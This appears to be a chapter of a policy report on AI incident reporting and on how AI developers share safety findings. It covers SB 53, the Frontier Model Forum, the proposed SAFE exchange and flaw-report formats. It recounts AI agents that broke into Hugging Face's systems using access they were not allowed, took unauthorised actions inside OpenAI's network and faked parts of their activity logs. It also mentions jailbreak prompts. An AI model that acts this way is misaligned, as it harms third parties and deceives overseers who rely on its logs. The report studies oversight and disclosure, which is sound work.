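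Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report. OpenAI told Reuters that the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour during training, evaluation or deployment, according to PYMNTS. The commentator Goryachev reports that on 22 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had opposed, to cover the monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen the law's cybersecurity requirements. Neither change would necessarily lower the threshold for reporting an incident.

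One compromise is to require reports of serious harm and invite reports of near misses. Wei and Heim, who compared nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries, discuss how mandatory reporting above a threshold can work together with voluntary reporting. In US aviation, for example, pilots report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

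AI companies would want similar protection. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what a company knew and when, which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use against it. OpenAI has reason to worry, because California's attorney general is investigating the breach. In November the White House task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That would remove only part of the risk, because federal agencies can't waive the claims of a state prosecutor or an injured company.

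### What a common record would have changed

A shared format would have been most useful between 17 and 20 July. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in contact on 17 July. By 20 July, Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, and some OpenAI staff had known since May that their company's agents were misbehaving. If Hugging Face had the server's name by 17 July and had shared it as a machine-readable indicator, like those banks exchange about malware, OpenAI's software could have recognised it that day.

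OpenAI was still running the tests, and on 19 July its agents took a further series of unauthorised actions inside OpenAI's own network. It stopped the evaluation only after investigating the resulting alert. A match up to three days sooner might have prevented those actions, but it could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which was over by 13 July. An earlier match would also have required Hugging Face to send the indicator to a company it had no reason to suspect, or publish it during a criminal investigation.

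A common identifier for the breach would have made the separate reports easier to connect later. One of the software flaws that the agents exploited has a CVE number, so the supplier's customers can look it up. But CVE doesn't number events, so anyone who wants to connect the police report, the EU notification and the companies' own accounts has to do it by hand.

The draft incident records from ETSI and ISO would put the companies' accounts into similar fields, although ETSI's has no field for the date of discovery. OpenAI could defend several discovery dates for this breach, from late May, when one of its teams noticed the unauthorised internet access, to 20 July, when it learned who the victim was. A common form would have to define which date counts as discovery. If it included only the date on which OpenAI learned who the victim was, the company's record would show disclosure within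 a day and leave out the missed alerts.

Plain prose achieved some of what people expect from a common format. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed. According to Mission Local, Anthropic and Meta have since reported unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called on those involved to release the details of the hack so that the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A detailed narrative is probably more useful than 30 standard fields to an engineer who wants to know whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

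### Who investigates

An incident record is limited to what its author chose to investigate. OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study its agents' behaviour. Mission Local reports that the researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their findings explain much about the agents' behaviour but very little about why people at OpenAI let the tests continue.

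No reporting rule required even this much. GovAI notes that the EU's regime does not call for an independent investigation, or for developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Its brief recommends that governments:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases;
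- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly;
- make developers plan and carry out repairs, and see that the lessons reach others.

A common schema could help trace agents, by giving them an identifier that a victim could look up, and could help pass on lessons. The other proposals need a law or a regulator. The first two proposals would have made the alert of 27 June a candidate for reporting, and the fifth would have protected the logs that investigators needed. But GovAI's brief leaves whoever writes the law to decide the hard question of how close a near miss has to be before a company must report it.

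The Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable to the existing law. It describes SB 53 as a first step and a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. It accepts that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and it considers how to sort incoming reports one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. Some of its contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports.

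That office can also accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's reporting rules if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent, according to the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack. If it accepts the system being designed in Washington, one report could satisfy both governments, which is what companies want from a common form. But the federal standard doesn't have to require a copy for California, so the state could receive fewer reports than it does now.

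## Exchange of safety findings between AI companies

Under AI incident laws, reports go to officials. Other developers may need the same information more urgently, because their own agents could fail in the same way, but they usually have to get it elsewhere. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent agent incidents only from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. Companies and researchers have therefore set up or proposed their own channels for sharing this information.

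### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that later proposed a common rating for jailbreaks, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the six companies taking part. They can share three kinds of information.

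| Kind | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | Weaknesses that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to get into or manipulate a model without permission | Likely attackers, their methods, technical indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, hacking, acting autonomously |

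The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, all related to safety or security. A company that receives a collection of jailbreak prompts could use them to train its filters, but not to advertise that a rival's model is easier to fool. The Forum deliberately limits the scope to the most serious risks of the most capable models, so a chatbot that approves ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin probably falls outside it.

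About a year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them improve their models. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, such as biology questions that a researcher or an attacker might ask.

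This is the Forum's own account, and it gives no number of warnings and no example of a flaw that one member fixed because of another's warning. The databases of terrorist and child abuse content, by contrast, publish yearly totals. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed that their agents were getting internet access they weren't allowed, which arguably counts as a capability of concern. Other developers disclosed similar incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own in July. The companies may have exchanged warnings privately before then, but there is no public evidence of it.

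Neither of the Forum's documents describes a schema. Six companies whose safety teams know one another can manage without one, using messages and shared files. That will be harder if the Forum includes other frontier developers and makes its sharing compatible with incident reporting, as it plans.

### Warnings that start a legal deadline

The Forum distinguishes sharing information from reporting an incident, which means formally notifying an authority about an event that meets set criteria. It warns that if sharing can trigger a duty to report, companies will share less.

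If one member's researchers told a rival that its model had helped someone break into a hospital's network, the warning would start the rival's five-day deadline under the EU's code of practice for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The rival's lawyers might therefore prefer not to receive such warnings.

A law could address this by barring regulators from using the warning as evidence against either company, while still requiring a report about the hospital. Exempting everything a company learns through the Forum would be risky, because a company could then delay reporting bad news by arranging to receive it there. The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they benefit from narrow reporting rules.

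The Forum thinks voluntary sharing is generally better than mandatory reporting for near misses. GovAI wants governments to make near-miss reporting mandatory.

### SAFE's draft rules

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would be open to many more organisations and set deadlines. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026, published the draft proposal on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors to the draft came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members.

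Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the events that members would have to report. They include an AI system getting into someone else's system without authorisation, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses.

In a hypothetical case, a retailer's coding agent finds a delivery company's password in a shared file and uses it to log in to that company's server. The retailer notices on Thursday 15 October. If every period starts that day, the deadlines that Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe would be as follows.

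| Time allowed | Date | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | | Tells the delivery company |
| 72 hours | 18 October | Notifies customers, if there is a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | 21 October | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | 14 November | Publishes a preliminary factual report, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
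| 90 days | 13 January | Provides an update on repairs |

The delivery company and the customers would hear first, which makes sense because they can change passwords. Other companies that use the same agent would have to wait until SAFE had received and interpreted the report. Neither Axios nor Cybersecurity Dive mentions a deadline for that step.

Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a company would have to report its agent's attack on a real server even if everyone had believed the server was a simulation.

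Members would also have to keep records of the agent's prompts, activity, calls to outside tools, permissions, and credentials. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder. A flight recorder is useful partly because pilots can't rewrite it. Agents faked parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face breach, so companies would need to store these records where the agent can't reach them.

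SAFE is modeled on NASA's confidential aviation reporting system, but the draft offers companies nothing like the waiver of penalties that encourages pilots to report. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Nvidia helped write the draft, and companies may become more cautious when they have an embarrassing incident to report.

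OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had caused the best-known incidents, were not members of the alliance in August. The Stack reported that they were still outside it on 2 September, when Nvidia handed the alliance over to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Techzine described the SAFE exchange at that point as something the alliance was expected to produce. If the exchange opens without the two companies, a member such as Hugging Face could report an attack by one of their agents but wouldn't have the prompts or permissions that explain why the agent attacked.

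### Failures that have no patch

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that AI agents need something like SAFE because vulnerability disclosure doesn't suit them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Krell says that when a model uses access it shouldn't have, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". Such failures are often behavioural, and may not recur when someone tries to reproduce them with the same agent.

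The point about identifiers is weaker. A flaw can have a CVE number before anyone has fixed it, and ATT&CK assigns identifiers to human attackers' methods, which can't be patched. Someone could assign identifiers to agents' behaviours in the same way, after deciding what counts as one behaviour.

Krell is right that fixing software won't cure the behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used a flaw with a CVE number, and patching it closes that route, but the agents can still look for another. Companies can also cut off an agent's internet access, give it passwords that expire within an hour, or make it ask a person before it deletes anything. Other companies can copy these measures. The Linux Foundation envisages that SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings, which would serve some of the purposes that a patch serves for ordinary software.

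Unpredictability is a more serious problem for a shared format because a company that tests for a reported failure can miss it. Suppose an agent tries to get around a restriction in 2% of its runs, and another company tests the same agent 50 times after reading a warning. The company has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of never seeing the behaviour and wrongly concluding that it has no problem. It would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A record therefore has to include how many times someone ran the agent, how often it failed, and which instructions and tools it had. CVE records don't include equivalent information because they mostly need to identify the affected versions.

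Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable data, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. Existing records support this, since the sources behind most cases in the Agent Incident Registry don't show whether safeguards worked. A near-miss report could name the safeguard that stopped the agent, so that another company could install it.

A near miss has no victim to complain, so a company that doesn't report one is unlikely to get caught. Companies also know only about the attempts their monitoring detects, so reports of near misses are more useful for finding patterns than for comparing companies.

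### One flaw report for several vendors

Outside researchers also find flaws, but the Forum's agreement covers only its members. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by Longpre, Appel and 32 others, proposes a standard AI Flaw Report. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Longpre and colleagues later built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI.

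Suppose a researcher finds a short piece of text that makes chatbots from three companies ignore their rules on medical advice. The report might look like this (the entries are invented, and some fields are omitted).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Anonymous |
| Systems and versions | One model each from companies A, B and C |
| Date of the flaw | 2 to 6 November |
| Description, with steps to reproduce it | The text, the settings and 300 sample conversations |
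| Policy violated | Each company's rules on medical advice |
| Severity | High |
| Prevalence | Works in 60% to 85% of attempts |
| People affected | Patients who follow the advice |

The prevalence field accounts for failures that don't happen every time. The policy field lets the researcher report behaviour that breaks a company's own rules even if no attacker was involved, so the warfarin answer would qualify. Some cases call for more information, such as a description of the harm if someone was hurt, or a working demonstration if the flaw is a security hole.

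Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive the researcher's report and send it to everyone affected. In this example, the centre's staff could confirm that the text works, send the report to A, B and C, and agree on a publication date. They could also ask companies D and E to try the text on models that the researcher never tested. FLARE-AI selects recipients based on the affected models that the researcher lists, so D and E wouldn't receive the report unless their models were listed.

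Agreeing on a date is a common problem in coordinated disclosure. If A fixes its model overnight and publishes the text, users of B and C are exposed. If everyone waits for the slowest company, A's customers don't learn what happened. Agreeing is even harder when C has released its model for anyone to download, because C can't change the copies people are already running.

A reporting form also can't give researchers the legal protection they often lack when they test AI systems. Longpre and Appel offer wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research. They also recommend bounties, which would encourage more reports but could give researchers a reason to exaggerate severity, as bug bounties may already do in software.

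### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The largest AI developers may soon have their own body to write reporting rules. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The organisation would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates US brokerage firms.

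Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to a report relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Its rules would cover testing before release, certifying outside auditors and reporting safety incidents. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

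The comparison with FINRA is weaker if the body has no government backing. US law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Fortune (2026) notes that no other federal agency has explicit legal power to delegate authority to self-regulatory bodies of this kind. A private authority could publish an excellent incident form, but developers could avoid using it by not joining. Stan notes that nobody has specified what enforcement powers the body would have.

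In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the leaders of three AI companies disagreed about how AI should be governed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency that could block a model's release from the first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum led by the United States. Only Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body, which would have federal oversight and could become mandatory.

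Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing them. Cohere competes with those companies, but his concern is reasonable even for an incident form. A rule that every developer must have staff on call around the clock to file reports would cost Cohere and Google roughly the same amount, but Google could absorb it far more easily. The companies that write the form also decide what counts as an incident, so they could set a threshold that excludes their own most common failures.

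The White House has since backed a voluntary approach, releasing a document with some of the leading AI companies. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the document as a path towards self-regulation. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

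### A classified centre for AI threats

Some findings are too sensitive for any of these channels. A developer might notice someone asking its model a series of questions about a pathogen, while an intelligence agency knows that a hostile state is trying to obtain that pathogen. Neither can judge the danger well without the other's information, and the agency's is secret.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center to combine information from companies and the government. Hersman is a researcher at GovAI and a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Companies would contribute suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and outputs, and findings about what their models can do, but not logs that identify users. The government would contribute intelligence and run classified tests of models. Hersman would start with biological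 risks because existing channels mostly cover cyberattacks.

Few people at the companies could see the results, because security clearances are slow to obtain and would go only to US citizens. Hersman expects a small core of cleared experts. Everyone else would get "tear line" products, which are reports with the most secret parts removed. A shared schema could help by marking which fields are safe to pass on. Foreign developers would still get less than their US competitors, and Hersman warns that export controls could make sharing difficult even with close allies.

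Hersman also wants firewalls to prevent punitive regulatory or law enforcement action based on the shared data. These would make companies more willing to report. But police may need to act on a report about someone who seems to be planning an attack, so the rules would have to define when the firewalls don't apply.

The US government has separately planned an AI information-sharing centre for operators of critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as the first such centre for a specific technology instead of an industry sector.

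### Antitrust and liability

Antitrust authorities may scrutinize competitors who exchange information, because it could help them coordinate prices or products. The risk depends on what they exchange. A rival can learn little about a company's plans from a jailbreak prompt, but could learn what the company will sell next year from a warning that its unreleased model has become good at designing proteins. The Forum's "capabilities of concern" are therefore more commercially sensitive than its other two categories. Limits on how recipients may use the information reduce this risk, but people who have read about a rival's model will still know about it when they plan their next product.

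As another safeguard, Hersman suggests that companies send their data to the fusion centre, which would combine it anonymously, instead of to one another. She also cites a 2014 statement by the two US antitrust agencies as a precedent for reducing the legal problem through well-designed sharing. However, anonymity can make findings harder to act on, because a developer that learns only that "a frontier model" helped with an attack doesn't know whether to look for the fault in its own model.

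Export controls are a separate problem because a company can face civil penalties or criminal liability for sharing a finding about a controlled weapon technology. Hersman points out that this makes it safer for companies to stay silent, and that removing the risk may require new legislation. She suggests protections like those in the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat indicators, though that law's future is uncertain.

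### Rival formats

The organisations that might set a common format have different members.

| | Forum's sharing agreement | Open Secure AI Alliance | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes, through Google DeepMind | Not at launch | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Not named |
| Hugging Face | No | Yes | Not named |

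The companies divide roughly by how they make money. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* describes the three absent companies as those most identified with closed models, which customers can use but not download. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that defenders need open models they can inspect and adapt. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run such models themselves, so it has a commercial reason to agree.

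Developers of closed models and developers of downloadable models would prefer different fields in a shared reporting form. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can see the conversation, suspend the user's account and change the model for everyone, so it could easily complete a form requiring account details and the date of the fix. A company that has released its model for download may have none of this information. It would prefer a form with fields for the exact copy of the model and the software around it, though the customer might be the only one able to fill them in. A count based on the first form would also make closed models look worse, because their developers can see more of what goes wrong.

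The Linux Foundation says that SAFE's processes would apply equally to open and proprietary systems, and the Standards Authority's plans don't rule out adopting SAFE's form. If the two groups choose different formats, software could translate between them, as it does between STIX and MISP. But companies would still need permission to share the findings. Microsoft, for example, belongs to both the Forum and the alliance. If it learned of an agent failure from Google through the Forum, the limits on permitted uses might prevent it from telling SAFE.
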